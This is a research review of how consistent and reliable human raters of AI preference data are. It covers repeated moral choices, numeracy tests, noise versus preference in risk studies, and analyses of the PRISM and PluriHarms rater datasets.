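In the larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people did the same task over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session and checked how far that person's models agreed. People who gave stable answers to the repeated pairs tended to have stable models too (a correlation of 0.65, slightly inflated because 12 of the 60 choices were the repeated pairs). Models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. This is the best evidence here that a single beta per person would capture a real difference between raters, since people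 who waver on one set of comparisons are also harder to predict on others.

Some of this consistency may come from following simple rules. The most stable participants relied on fewer features of the patients, and did so more heavily as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these people had settled their views or were saving effort. A person can be very consistent by ignoring most of the information on the screen, as Carla does when she always picks the more detailed answer.

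Both studies probably understate the differences in reliability in an ordinary pool of raters. The larger study had 1,410 participants, but its analysis covers only those who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. These criteria presumably excluded many of the least reliable people.

Expertise may also affect reliability. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters identified techniques of social influence in texts and labelled some items both before and after the main project. Their self-agreement averaged 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Experts averaged 0.51 and non-experts 0.39. Some of the changed labels may have been improvements, since people learn from labelling.

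### Changes from moment to moment

A consistent rater can still be inattentive at times. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, a test of choice blindness, raters noticed only 9% of the swaps. In earlier research, people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces, and between a third and a half when the swap reversed their moral or political attitudes.

Of the 50 raters, 39 flagged none of their four swaps. If every rater had the same 9% chance of flagging each swap, about 34 would have flagged none. The result therefore gives little sign that some raters are much more alert than others, although four swaps per person would be unlikely to reveal such a difference. Nine raters flagged nothing at the time but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and not wanted to object.

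Wu also told 15 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine of them almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Several accepted it much more often when their first reply had given the choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 52%. Models that caught the error often did so by checking their earlier text, which the human raters did not have. The experiment therefore measures memory and attention after a choice, not whether the rater would make the same choice again.

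Ratings can also get worse during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. Average accuracy was 95%, but one person was nearly perfect for the first 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. A single beta for that person would be too low for the first part of the session and too high for the rest. The study's three example raters were chosen because their accuracy drifted, so the study does not show how common drift is.

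Changes between days are harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. When all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, their agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, kappa was 0.33 lower. Long gaps between labels came mostly in later batches, when the raters were under academic pressure, so fatigue is one possible cause. But 0.98 is suspiciously high for sentiment labels, and the raters may have conferred when they worked at the same time.

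*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is better controlled, but it had only two raters. They labelled "not this but that" contrasts in research papers, with 80 repeated items hidden among the rest. The first rater kept the same label on 61 of the repeats and the second on 67. The second rater also called 5.6% of one group of items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

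A general shift in mood like that one distorts scores on a scale, but it should do less harm in a preference comparison, where the rater judges both answers in the same mood. It becomes a problem when the mood favours one kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work may strain raters and lead them to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no data from raters, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. They propose an audit to check whether preferences drift over a session or after a run of upsetting prompts.

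They calculate that if strain affects a fifth of all ratings and makes the comforting answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those ratings, an even contest becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and shared conditions also make it harder to measure precisely. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and judgments within a team have a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)).

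### Person, item and moment

The item being rated has the clearest effect on how consistent raters are. Almost everyone is consistent when one option is plainly better, but many people waver when the options are close or the content is contested. In PluriHarms, the harm theme alone accounts for about half of the variation in the inconsistency ratio.

The person's share is 11% in PluriHarms and about 61% in the kidney study. The PluriHarms figure is probably too low as a measure of general reliability, because the ratio cancels out much of a rater's random error. The kidney figure is probably too high for ordinary ratings, because it applies to the hardest choices and includes some error from the model's poor fit. The share for preference comparisons of AI answers could lie anywhere between the two, and it should be larger in datasets with many close comparisons. Raters do seem to differ in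 lasting ways, but a developer would see little of this on easy pairs.

Nobody has a comparable figure for the effect of a rater's state at the time of rating. This effect is mixed into the residual, together with chance and each rater's difficulties with particular topics. Some of it may also be counted in the person's share. If a rater does all her work in one sitting on a bad day, every rating she gives will be a little worse, and her data will look exactly like those of someone who is always that unreliable. The kidney studies largely avoid this problem because their participants came back on several days, which raters for most AI preference datasets do not do.

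## Does numeracy predict consistent choices?

A developer can measure a rater's reliability by having her judge the same pairs on several different days, as the kidney researchers did, but this takes weeks. A short numeracy test might predict her consistency in far less time, since a rater who misreads a percentage can easily pick the wrong answer. Almost all the evidence on numeracy and consistency comes from studies of gambles and medical statistics, so it is only indirect evidence about how people rate AI answers.

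### A three-minute test

People are poor judges of their own numeracy. Ghazal, Cokely and Garcia-Retamero (2014), in *Predicting biases in very highly educated samples*, cite a survey in which 70% of subjects called themselves good with numbers, but only 2% of those people answered three basic questions correctly. Researchers therefore prefer to test people with problems. An 11-question test from 2001 asks, for example, how many people out of 1,000 will get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. Questions like this are too easy for educated people, and doctors in training in the UK averaged 95% on them.

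The Berlin Numeracy Test is harder. To build it, Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (*Measuring Risk Literacy*, 2012) gave 28 candidate questions to 300 people in Berlin, most of them current or former students. They kept four, chosen so that about half of the people who reach each question get it right. The computer version asks two or three of them, with a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. The score, from 1 to 4, shows which quarter of the educated population the person falls in. The test takes less than three minutes on average.

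One question is about a forest where 20% of the mushrooms are red and the rest are brown or white. Of the red mushrooms, 20% are poisonous, as are 5% of the others. How likely is it that a poisonous mushroom is red?

The easiest method is to imagine 100 mushrooms. Twenty are red, and 4 of those (20%) are poisonous. The other 80 are not red, and 4 of those (5%) are poisonous. So 4 of the 8 poisonous mushrooms are red, and the answer is 50%. Someone who answers 20% has confused the chance that a red mushroom is poisonous with the chance that a poisonous one is red. Turning percentages into counts also helps with the two drug answers.

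Cokely and colleagues checked the test in 21 studies with 5,336 people in 15 countries. Scores taken five days apart correlated at 0.91, though only 13 people took the test twice. The test is hard for online workers. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 49% of 1,612 people scored in the lowest of the four groups and 13% in the highest. For such populations, Cokely and colleagues recommend adding three easier questions from an older test, which spreads the scores evenly around the middle.

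### Numeracy, schooling and intelligence

People who do well on a numeracy test also tend to have more schooling and score higher on intelligence tests. If numeracy were just a stand-in for education, a developer could ask raters about their degrees instead of testing their numeracy.

Ghazal and colleagues tested this on 5,408 people in the Netherlands, of whom 3,990 had followed a link in a newspaper article about statistics and 1,418 took part in a national numeracy survey. Everyone took the Berlin test, made three financial choices and judged a fictional drug trial. In the trial, 80 of the 800 people who did not take the drug died after a heart attack, compared with 16 of the 100 who took it. The death rate was higher with the drug (16%) than without it (10%), although the raw counts make the drug look effective.

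The table shows how well numeracy predicted the answers. A coefficient of 0.20 means that people one standard deviation higher in numeracy did 0.20 standard deviations better on the task.

| Group and task | Numeracy alone | Numeracy, after allowing for age, gender and education | Education, in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper readers, financial choices | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Newspaper readers, drug trial | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
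| Survey participants, financial choices | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Survey participants, drug trial | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Numeracy predicted performance better than education did in all four comparisons, and it remained nearly as predictive after the researchers controlled for education. But the effects are small, as adding numeracy to the models explained only 2.5% to 4% more of the variation in people's answers. The relationship may be stronger in a more typical population, since 61% of the newspaper readers got every numeracy question right.

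The drug trial is the more convincing of the two tasks because it has a correct answer. For the financial choices, Ghazal and colleagues gave credit for picking the option that pays more on average. Someone who took 100 euros for certain over a 75% chance of 200 euros lost a point, although she may have thought it through and preferred certainty.

Numerate people were also better at knowing when they were wrong. Among the newspaper readers, 27% of those with the lowest numeracy score were overconfident about their judgment of the drug, compared with 8% of those with the highest.

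The Dutch studies did not measure intelligence or cognitive reflection, but Cokely and colleagues measured both in their Berlin sample. The Berlin numeracy test correlated 0.48 with a test of abstract reasoning and 0.51 with the cognitive reflection test, so it shares about a quarter of its variance with each. They also used the numeracy test to predict how well people understood everyday claims about risk, such as those in toothpaste advertisements and weather forecasts. The coefficient was 0.29 for numeracy alone, 0.24 after controlling for abstract reasoning and 0.17 after controlling for cognitive reflection. Numeracy therefore predicted some understanding that the other two tests did not, but the claims are full of numbers and closely resemble the numeracy test.

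In *Do Errors on Classic Decision Biases Happen Fast or Slow?*, Corser, Voss and Jasper (2024) asked 172 students to predict six rolls of a die with four red faces and two green ones, imagining a prize of $1 for each correct prediction. The best strategy is to say red every time, which gets four right on average. Most students predicted four reds and two greens, which gets only 3.3 right on average. Among students in the upper half for numeracy, 33% said red every time, compared with 7% in the lower half. The study measured general ability with scores on the ACT, an American college admission test. These scores had a correlation of 0.60 with numeracy, but when the statistical model included both, only numeracy predicted the choice of strategy.

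The same students also chose between trays of marbles. For example, a small tray might offer a 10% chance of winning, while a large tray held more winning marbles but offered only a 9% chance. On this task, numeracy and ACT scores each independently predicted performance. Students who took longer did better with the marbles but worse with the die, probably because anyone who understands the die problem can answer it at once. Response time is therefore an unreliable sign of careless work.

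### The same gamble in two formats

These studies show that numerate people get more questions right, but someone can be accurate on average and still change their mind often. Ashby (2017) tested consistency directly in *Numeracy predicts preference consistency* by giving people the same choices in two formats.

In the first study, 180 Mechanical Turk workers took the Berlin test and chose between 21 pairs of gambles. In one pair, the riskier gamble had a 25% chance of paying 126 points and otherwise paid 8, while the safer one had a 54% chance of paying 59 points and otherwise paid 34. Participants first chose from written descriptions of the gambles. Later they saw the same pairs without descriptions and could learn about each gamble only by playing it for free, up to 100 times, before choosing. Ashby counted a participant as consistent on a pair if she picked the same gamble both times.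 He excluded people who had failed a simple check, such as by preferring 10 points to 160, and people who never tried the gambles, which left 151 participants.

Consistency rose by three percentage points with each point on the numeracy scale, or nine percentage points over the whole scale from 1 to 4. The result was barely significant (p = .048), and numeracy explained 3% of the variation between people. If inconsistency comes from random departures from a usual choice, a rise in consistency from 60% to 69% corresponds to a beta about one and a half times as large.

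The second column of the table shows that the actual averages do not follow a straight line. The lowest scorers clearly differed from the rest, but the highest scorers were no more consistent than people with a score of 2.

| Berlin score | Same choice in both formats, first study | Same choice in both formats, second study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 69% | 57% |
| 3 | 74% | 58% |
| 4 | 69% | 69% |

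Even 59% overstates how closely choices in the two formats were related, because most people preferred the safer gamble, and anyone who picks it every time is perfectly consistent. The lowest scorers took the riskier gamble 26% of the time in one format and 34% in the other. Someone who chose at those rates independently in each format would still match on 58% of pairs. Numeracy was unrelated to how often people took risks, however, so a preference for safety does not explain why the more numerate were more consistent.

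More numerate participants chose more consistently, but they did not make better-paying choices in either format. This hardly mattered, because the largest gap in average payoff between two gambles in a pair was about ten points, worth a quarter of a cent.

Ashby suspected that numerate people were more consistent because they explored better. They switched between the gambles less often and spent more of their free plays on the riskier one, so what they saw may have been closer to the written odds. To test this, he ran a second study in which 144 new people each watched 100 plays of each gamble, with outcomes in exact proportion to the odds. The slope was again 0.03, but this time it was not significant (p = .19, R-squared of .01), and Ashby concluded that equal information had "eliminated" the relationship.

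The results do not support that conclusion, because the slope was the same in both studies and only the uncertainty was larger in the second. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.06 in the first study and from about −0.02 to 0.08 in the second, so the second result is compatible with no effect and also with a larger one. One reason for the wider interval is that the second study had only five pairs of gambles, which measure each person's consistency much less precisely than the first study's 21. In a footnote, Ashby calculates that the second study had a 25% chance of detecting the effect and would have needed 896 people for a 90% chance.

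The first study does not settle whether exploration matters either. When Ashby controlled for how people had explored the gambles, the p-value for numeracy rose only from .048 to .06. Numerate people may be more consistent because they gather better information, because they handle the same information better, or for both reasons. The difference matters to developers because, if information is the cause, presenting the answers more clearly would help less numerate raters catch up.

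### Wording, bets and training

A change of wording can push many people in the same direction. In *Numeracy and decision making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) ran four experiments on how numeracy affects such errors. In one, people rated students' exam results, described either as, say, 80% correct or as 20% incorrect. The wording influenced less numerate people's ratings more. Another experiment compared percentages with frequencies, such as 10% with 10 out of 100, and a third tested whether people prefer 9 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10.

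Zhu and Feldman later repeated all four experiments with 860 Mechanical Turk workers, after committing to their methods in advance. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, called the replication broadly successful, but FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The disagreement is mostly about the experiment comparing percentages with frequencies, which gave a clear result when Zhu and Feldman used the full range of numeracy scores but not when they divided people into high and low numeracy, as the original researchers had done. The framing result held up either way, but differences in how people of high and low numeracy responded to the wording explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings.

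In the fourth experiment, more numerate people made less sensible judgments. One group rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no penalty for losing. Another group rated the same bet, except that losing cost 5 cents. The second bet is plainly worse, but among more numerate people it tended to get higher ratings, probably because they compare numbers more readily and $9 looks large next to 5 cents. Zhu and Feldman replicated this effect.

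Other evidence suggests that mathematical skill does not always prevent inconsistent choices. *Decision paradoxes motivating prospect theory* reports that a set of well-known violations of expected utility theory becomes more common as numerical ability rises. Savage, a professional statistician, famously made a pair of choices that violated the theory in this way.

Most of these studies compare people who already differ in numeracy but also differ in many other ways. Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021), in *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, tried to change people's numeracy. They randomly assigned online participants to six short sessions of either numerical estimation, such as judging the sum of two clouds of dots, or a memory exercise. The four estimation groups then averaged between 3.7 and 4.0 on a seven-question numeracy test, and the memory group averaged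 3.4.

Participants then estimated risks that constrain one another. For example, the chance that someone steals from you in the next five years cannot be lower than the chance in the next year. People who had practised estimation gave inconsistent answers 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the memory group (p = .07). A second scoring method gave p = .02, but the averages printed for it run in the opposite direction, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Fewer than half of the eligible recruits completed the study, and the usual links between numeracy and responses on the framing and bets tasks did not appear in this sample. The experiment is weak evidence that better numeracy causes more consistent judgments, and it is the only one of its kind that Chesney and colleagues knew of.

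### When noise looks like taste

Economists long debated whether people with lower cognitive ability dislike risk more. The debate matters for raters because it shows how random error can be mistaken for a preference.

Many studies measure attitudes to risk with a price list. In a typical list, each of 20 rows offers a choice between a 50% chance of $300 and a sure payment, which rises from $0 in the first row to $190 in the last. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble in the first 15 rows, is indifferent at $150, and takes the sure payment in the last four. Someone who chooses at random takes the gamble about ten times. A researcher who counts these choices will conclude that this person dislikes risk, even though the answers contain no information about the person's preferences. If people with lower ability answer more randomly, this list will make them look more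 averse to risk.

If most of a list's rows are on the other side of the balance point, a person who answers at random will instead seem to enjoy risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, gave both kinds of list to a large group drawn from the general Danish population. Higher cognitive ability was associated with less risk aversion on one list and more on the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) also fitted a model that let people differ in how noisily they choose, much as a separate beta for each rater does. In that model, ability and risk aversion were no longer significantly related.

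*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 30 studies with 18,422 participants. The average correlation between cognitive ability and risk aversion was −0.03 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.02). It averaged −0.10 in tasks where random choice looks like risk aversion and 0.02 in balanced tasks.

This supports the noise explanation, but the remaining tasks fit it less well. In tasks where random choices look like a taste for risk, higher ability should go with more risk aversion, but the average correlation was only 0.01. An earlier meta-analysis by Lilleholt, which also included gambles that people learned about by trying them, found that people with higher ability tended to take slightly more risk when only gains were at stake. Ability and risk preferences may therefore be weakly linked.

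Some direct evidence links higher ability to fewer errors. Among 672 students in Zurich who worked down a list of choices between a gamble and a sure payment, 5.7% switched between the two more than once, which no stable preference can explain. Students with higher abstract reasoning scores did this less often (a correlation of −0.21).

A developer could make the same mistake with numeracy and ratings. Suppose numerate raters pick the full answer over the 50% answer in 80% of comparisons, and less numerate raters pick it in 60%. Both groups could have the same preferences and still produce these rates if the less numerate group's beta were 0.3 times as large, but the developer might conclude that the less numerate group cares less about detail.

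To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs some pairs where the numerate raters mostly choose the short answer, say 80% of the time. If the less numerate raters are noisier, they will choose it less often, about 60% of the time. If they like short answers more than the numerate raters do, they will choose it more than 80% of the time.

### Does consistency itself repeat?

Numeracy can predict consistency only if consistency is a lasting feature of a person. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) treat it as one in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between two accounts without knowing which account would pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. Two choices contradict each other if, for example, a person chooses bundle A when she could have afforded B, and in another round chooses B when A would have been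 cheaper. The consistency score measures how much money a person in effect wastes through such contradictions.

Choi and colleagues reported in the working paper that scores varied widely between people and were higher among those with more education and income. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth. The link remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, family structure, attitudes to risk and personality, so the score seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory. But it does not measure care alone, because a person who splits the tokens equally in every round, whatever the exchange rate, gets a perfect score with almost no thought.

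In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who score high on such a test do so again when they retake it. They used eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total, including the data from Choi and colleagues. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. It is 1 if everyone's score repeats exactly and 0 if all the differences are due to chance. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values between 0.5 and 0.75 are moderate.

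In the main replication, 148 people recruited through Prolific decided how to share imaginary money with their best friend at varying exchange rates. Each person did the task twice in each of three screen layouts.

| Comparison of consistency scores | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Same layout, same session (three layouts) | 0.43 to 0.52 |
| Different layouts, same session | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Same layout, about five months apart | 0.51 |
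| Two halves of the task in the data from Choi and colleagues | 0.50 |

These figures are for the index that measures wasted money. A second index, which counts how many choices are consistent with one another, gave similar figures in most datasets but only 0.16 in the data from Choi and colleagues.

About half of the variation is chance, and most of the rest seems to be a lasting difference between people, since reliability was no lower after five months than after a few minutes. Longer tests would be more reliable. The 0.50 in the last row comes from comparing two halves of about 12 rounds each, and by the usual correction for length, the full 25 rounds would have a reliability of about 0.67.

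Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to how little participants differed in consistency. Most were highly consistent, so even modest measurement errors could change their ranking. Letting participants revise some of their choices did not make the scores more reliable, which suggests that slips were not the main problem. The researchers present this explanation as tentative because a better way of prompting revisions might have caught more slips.

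A person's first score predicted her second about half as accurately as assuming that she was average. A developer who relies on each rater's score alone could therefore misjudge individual raters. A safer estimate lies between the rater's own score and the average, and is closer to the average when the test is short.

### What unreliable scores do to a correlation

Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula for this attenuation is

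observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second measure).

If the true correlation between numeracy and consistency is 0.30, and the reliability is 0.5 for the consistency score and 0.8 for the numeracy test, the observed correlation will be about 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.19. A study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 215 to detect one of 0.19. A study with samples the size of Ashby's would be quite likely to miss a real relationship.

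The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true correlation from an observed one. Ashby's first study found a correlation of 0.16, and the true correlation would be 0.25 if the same two reliabilities applied. But nobody has measured the reliability of his consistency scores, and the correction also widens the plausible range, from between zero and about 0.31 to between zero and about 0.5.

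Noise matters less to a developer who uses a numeracy test to choose raters than it does to a researcher. The researcher has to measure consistency with a short task, but the developer cares about consistency over thousands of comparisons, where chance mostly averages out. Only the noise in the numeracy test then lowers the correlation, so in the example the test would have a correlation of 0.30 × √0.8 = 0.27 with long-run consistency. Hiring only the top-scoring half of applicants would raise the pool's average consistency by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a modest gain for a three-minute test, and it requires turning away half of the applicants.

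### Numeracy in defence of an opinion

Numeracy helps only if a person applies it consistently. In 2017, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic proposed that people with high reasoning ability apply it selectively, to protect beliefs they value. They called this motivated numeracy.

Their experiment used the same kind of trap as the Dutch drug question, with a table in which the raw counts suggest one conclusion and the proportions another. When the table was about a skin cream, more numerate people were more likely to read it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, numeracy helped people much more if the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate members of the two political camps therefore disagreed more than the least numerate did. One explanation is that people do the arithmetic only if they dislike the conclusion the raw counts suggest.

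*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) repeated the experiment on a large scale with a fixed analysis plan. People still tended to favour the reading that matched their politics, but greater numeracy did not reliably strengthen this tendency. The original claim that numeracy deepens political disagreement is therefore doubtful, though both studies are consistent with the weaker claim that numeracy does not remove the bias.

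A numerate rater who distrusts drug companies might check the percentages carefully when an answer recommends a drug and accept them unchecked when an answer advises against one. Even if she did very well on the mushroom question and gave the same ratings every time, her errors would all favour the answers that advise against drugs.

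## Do rater traits predict the quality of ratings of AI answers?

Choosing between gambles is quite different from judging a chatbot's answers. A few researchers have studied raters of AI answers directly. The two largest analyses both use the PRISM dataset but seem to contradict each other. In one, older raters, Americans and people with some knowledge of language models are more reliable, while in the other, hardly any characteristic makes a difference.

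### Betas that vary with age and country

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let beta depend on who is rating:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β(x) × (r(A) − r(B))), where β(x) = x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γ₃₈x₃₈.

All raters share the scores *r*. The *x* values record eleven characteristics, such as age, education, religion and familiarity with language models, mostly as yes-or-no entries. Each γ is the amount an entry adds to beta. The first entry has a fixed weight of 1, which lets the model separate beta from the scores.

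In the first turn of each PRISM conversation, a rater scored several models' answers to one prompt. Liu, Lu and Sun turned these scores into 42,306 comparisons and published 12 of the 37 coefficients they estimated. The table's last column assumes that each trait's comparison group has a beta of 1, which means it picks the better answer 73% of the time when the score gap is 1.

| Trait | Added to beta | Published 95% interval | Picks the better answer, score gap of 1 |
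|---|---|---|---|
| Age 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 | 78% |
| Age 45–54 | +0.252 | 0.247 to 0.257 | 78% |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 | 77% |
| Age 35–44 | +0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 | 77% |
| Lives in the US | +0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 | 76% |
| Never married | +0.130 | 0.126 to 0.134 | 76% |
| Male | +0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 | 74% |
| Works full-time | +0.024 | 0.019 to 0.030 | 74% |
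| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 | 73% |
| Religion "other" | −0.035 | −0.048 to −0.023 | 72% |
| Education "other" | −0.050 | −0.060 to −0.041 | 72% |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 | 72% |

The effects are additive, so an American aged 55 to 64 who is somewhat familiar with language models would have a beta of 1.64 and would pick the better answer 84% of the time.

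The published intervals are far too narrow, for two reasons. The first is that a single choice gives limited information about beta, and gives the most when beta times the score gap is about 2.4. Suppose men and women each made half of the comparisons, every comparison had that ideal gap, and betas were close to 1. The margin of error on the difference between men and women would then be about ±0.03, roughly eight times the published one. Smaller betas would allow a narrower margin, but only if score gaps were typically around ten or more. Liu, Lu and Sun's two example pairs of answers have gaps of 0.02 and 1.5.

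The second reason is that their formula treats all 42,306 comparisons as independent, although about 1,500 people made roughly 28 each. Many comparisons also share a score, since a rater who scores four answers to one prompt produces six comparisons. Extra comparisons from one 60-year-old woman add little information about other people her age. If individual betas have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each sex, a sample of 750 men and 750 women leaves a margin of error of ±0.05 on the difference between the two averages, even if the researchers know every person's beta exactly.

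With realistic margins of error, the effects of gender, full-time work and fluency could easily be due to chance. The effects of age and familiarity are probably too large to be explained that way.

### Reliable or just typical?

Even a well-established coefficient would not show that a group rates more carefully, because a group with unusual tastes also gets a low beta.

For example, suppose one group is as careful as everyone else, but its own scores match the shared ones on only three-quarters of pairs and are reversed on the rest. When two answers' scores differ by 1, its members pick the answer with the higher shared score on 73% of the matching pairs and 27% of the reversed ones, or 62% overall. The model would give them a beta of 0.47. The coefficient for Americans could therefore mean that they rate more carefully, or only that the shared scores are closer to American tastes.

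Liu, Lu and Sun assume that a rater's traits are unrelated to the prompts and answers she judges, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, which may also affect the results. If older people tend to ask about subjects where the reward model underestimates how much the answers differ in quality, they will seem more reliable than they are.

Familiarity with language models is the trait most closely related to skill at this task, but other evidence on it is less favourable. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to look up information. When its first answer was wrong, those with more trust and familiarity were less likely to reach the right answer, while those with more digital literacy were more likely to. People who are used to chatbots may agree more about what a good answer looks like but still overlook errors.

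### No link with the inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether rater traits predict the inconsistency ratio, which measures how much a rater's scores vary within one harm theme, relative to her scores overall. Their model of the PluriHarms data included 14 characteristics of 97 raters, and none reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated change in the ratio was 0.008 (standard error 0.009) for each step up the education scale and 0.000 (standard error 0.001) for each additional year of age.

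Adding the traits to the model hardly reduced the unexplained differences between raters, and the researchers report the same pattern in PRISM. They say the few traits that occasionally reached significance had effects too small to be useful. They grant that small effects may exist, but conclude that the lack of moderate or large ones rules out "simple screening strategies".

That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 97 people. A sample that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.28, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.15. The coefficients also look small partly because raters' average ratios vary so little (the standard deviation is about 0.09). Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than men's, which is about half a standard deviation, though the confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.09. The standard error for age is large enough to allow a difference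 of about 0.06 between raters 30 years apart.

The ratio also cancels out much of a rater's general noisiness, so a rater who adds random error to all her scores will have a low beta in the first analysis but a nearly normal ratio in the second. Both results could be correct if younger raters are a little more careless across all their ratings.

PluriHarms has one clear advantage over PRISM: differences between groups cannot come from different prompts, because each participant rated all 150 requests in random order (*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, 2026). But all the participants were in the US, so this dataset cannot test the effect of living there.

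It also shows how a trait can predict people's judgments without predicting their consistency. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower harm ratings, while those who used social media more or had seen more toxic content online gave higher ones. Yet education had no detectable link with the inconsistency ratio. If educated people also disagree with others about which answers are best, a model with shared scores will count part of that disagreement as a difference in reliability.

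Neither analysis includes numeracy. Education is the closest substitute, but it was a weaker predictor than a numeracy test in the Dutch studies of risk judgments.

### Raters who took a reasoning test

No published study seems to have tested people's numeracy and then had them make preference comparisons between AI answers. The closest is an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) on how well people can judge an AI model with more knowledge than they have.

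Each of 192 people from Prolific answered four questions with two options each. One question was about contract law, one about evidence law, one about medicine and one about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, before giving a final answer. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and for each person it had answered exactly three of the four questions correctly. Afterwards, participants took the Berlin numeracy test with three easier questions added, a test of syllogisms, a logic puzzle and a cognitive reflection test made up mostly of verbal trick questions. (If you pass the person in second place in a race, what place are you in?)

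People answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Accuracy correlated with numeracy (0.25) and the syllogism test (0.15), but not significantly with cognitive reflection or the puzzle. With 192 people, the 95% confidence interval for the numeracy correlation is about 0.11 to 0.38.

A correlation of 0.25 is quite high for a score that depends heavily on luck because it is based on only four questions. But it may not reflect skill at judging AI answers. GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have beaten the average participant. More numerate people may have scored higher because they caught more of the model's errors or because they overruled it less often when it was right. Everyone also took the tests in the same session as the main task, so people who tried harder that day may have done better on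 both. Numeracy was not a significant predictor in Recchia and colleagues' fuller statistical models, which included question topic and other factors.

The second study gave people more time and more questions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar topics, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Their accuracy averaged between 73% and 74%, again slightly below the model's own 75%. Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no detectable difference, and neither did being a native English speaker. Differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between people (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale). Research often made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Most participants shared this error, so selecting them by background would not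 have removed it.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid workers on Mechanical Turk to write difficult reading-comprehension questions and recorded signs of shortcuts, such as working quickly, writing little and copying from the passage. Among 49 workers who also took numerical and verbal tests of cognitive reflection, these signs correlated moderately with test scores. Writing questions is a different task from rating answers, but a rater who skims can take similar shortcuts.

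*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) had 24 participants judge whether a model had correctly answered questions from an established critical-thinking test. Participants did not have to solve the questions themselves, so the test did not measure their own critical thinking.

### Experts, screened raters and the crowd

According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), the developers of Llama 2 tested workers' reading and writing skills and their understanding of the guidelines. The paper mentions no numeracy test, and it is unclear whether the developers tested the people who compared answers or only those who wrote example answers.

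Raters who pass a relevant test can still make many mistakes. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 university students judge AI answers to competition-level maths problems, half of which were wrong. To qualify, the students had judged six other AI solutions and found the step where any error occurred, with at most one mistake on the harder problems. In the main study, working without paper or a calculator, they were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is only four judgments out of 152, but the reasoning clearly did not help much. The study did not include people who had failed the entry test, so it does not show how much screening improved accuracy.

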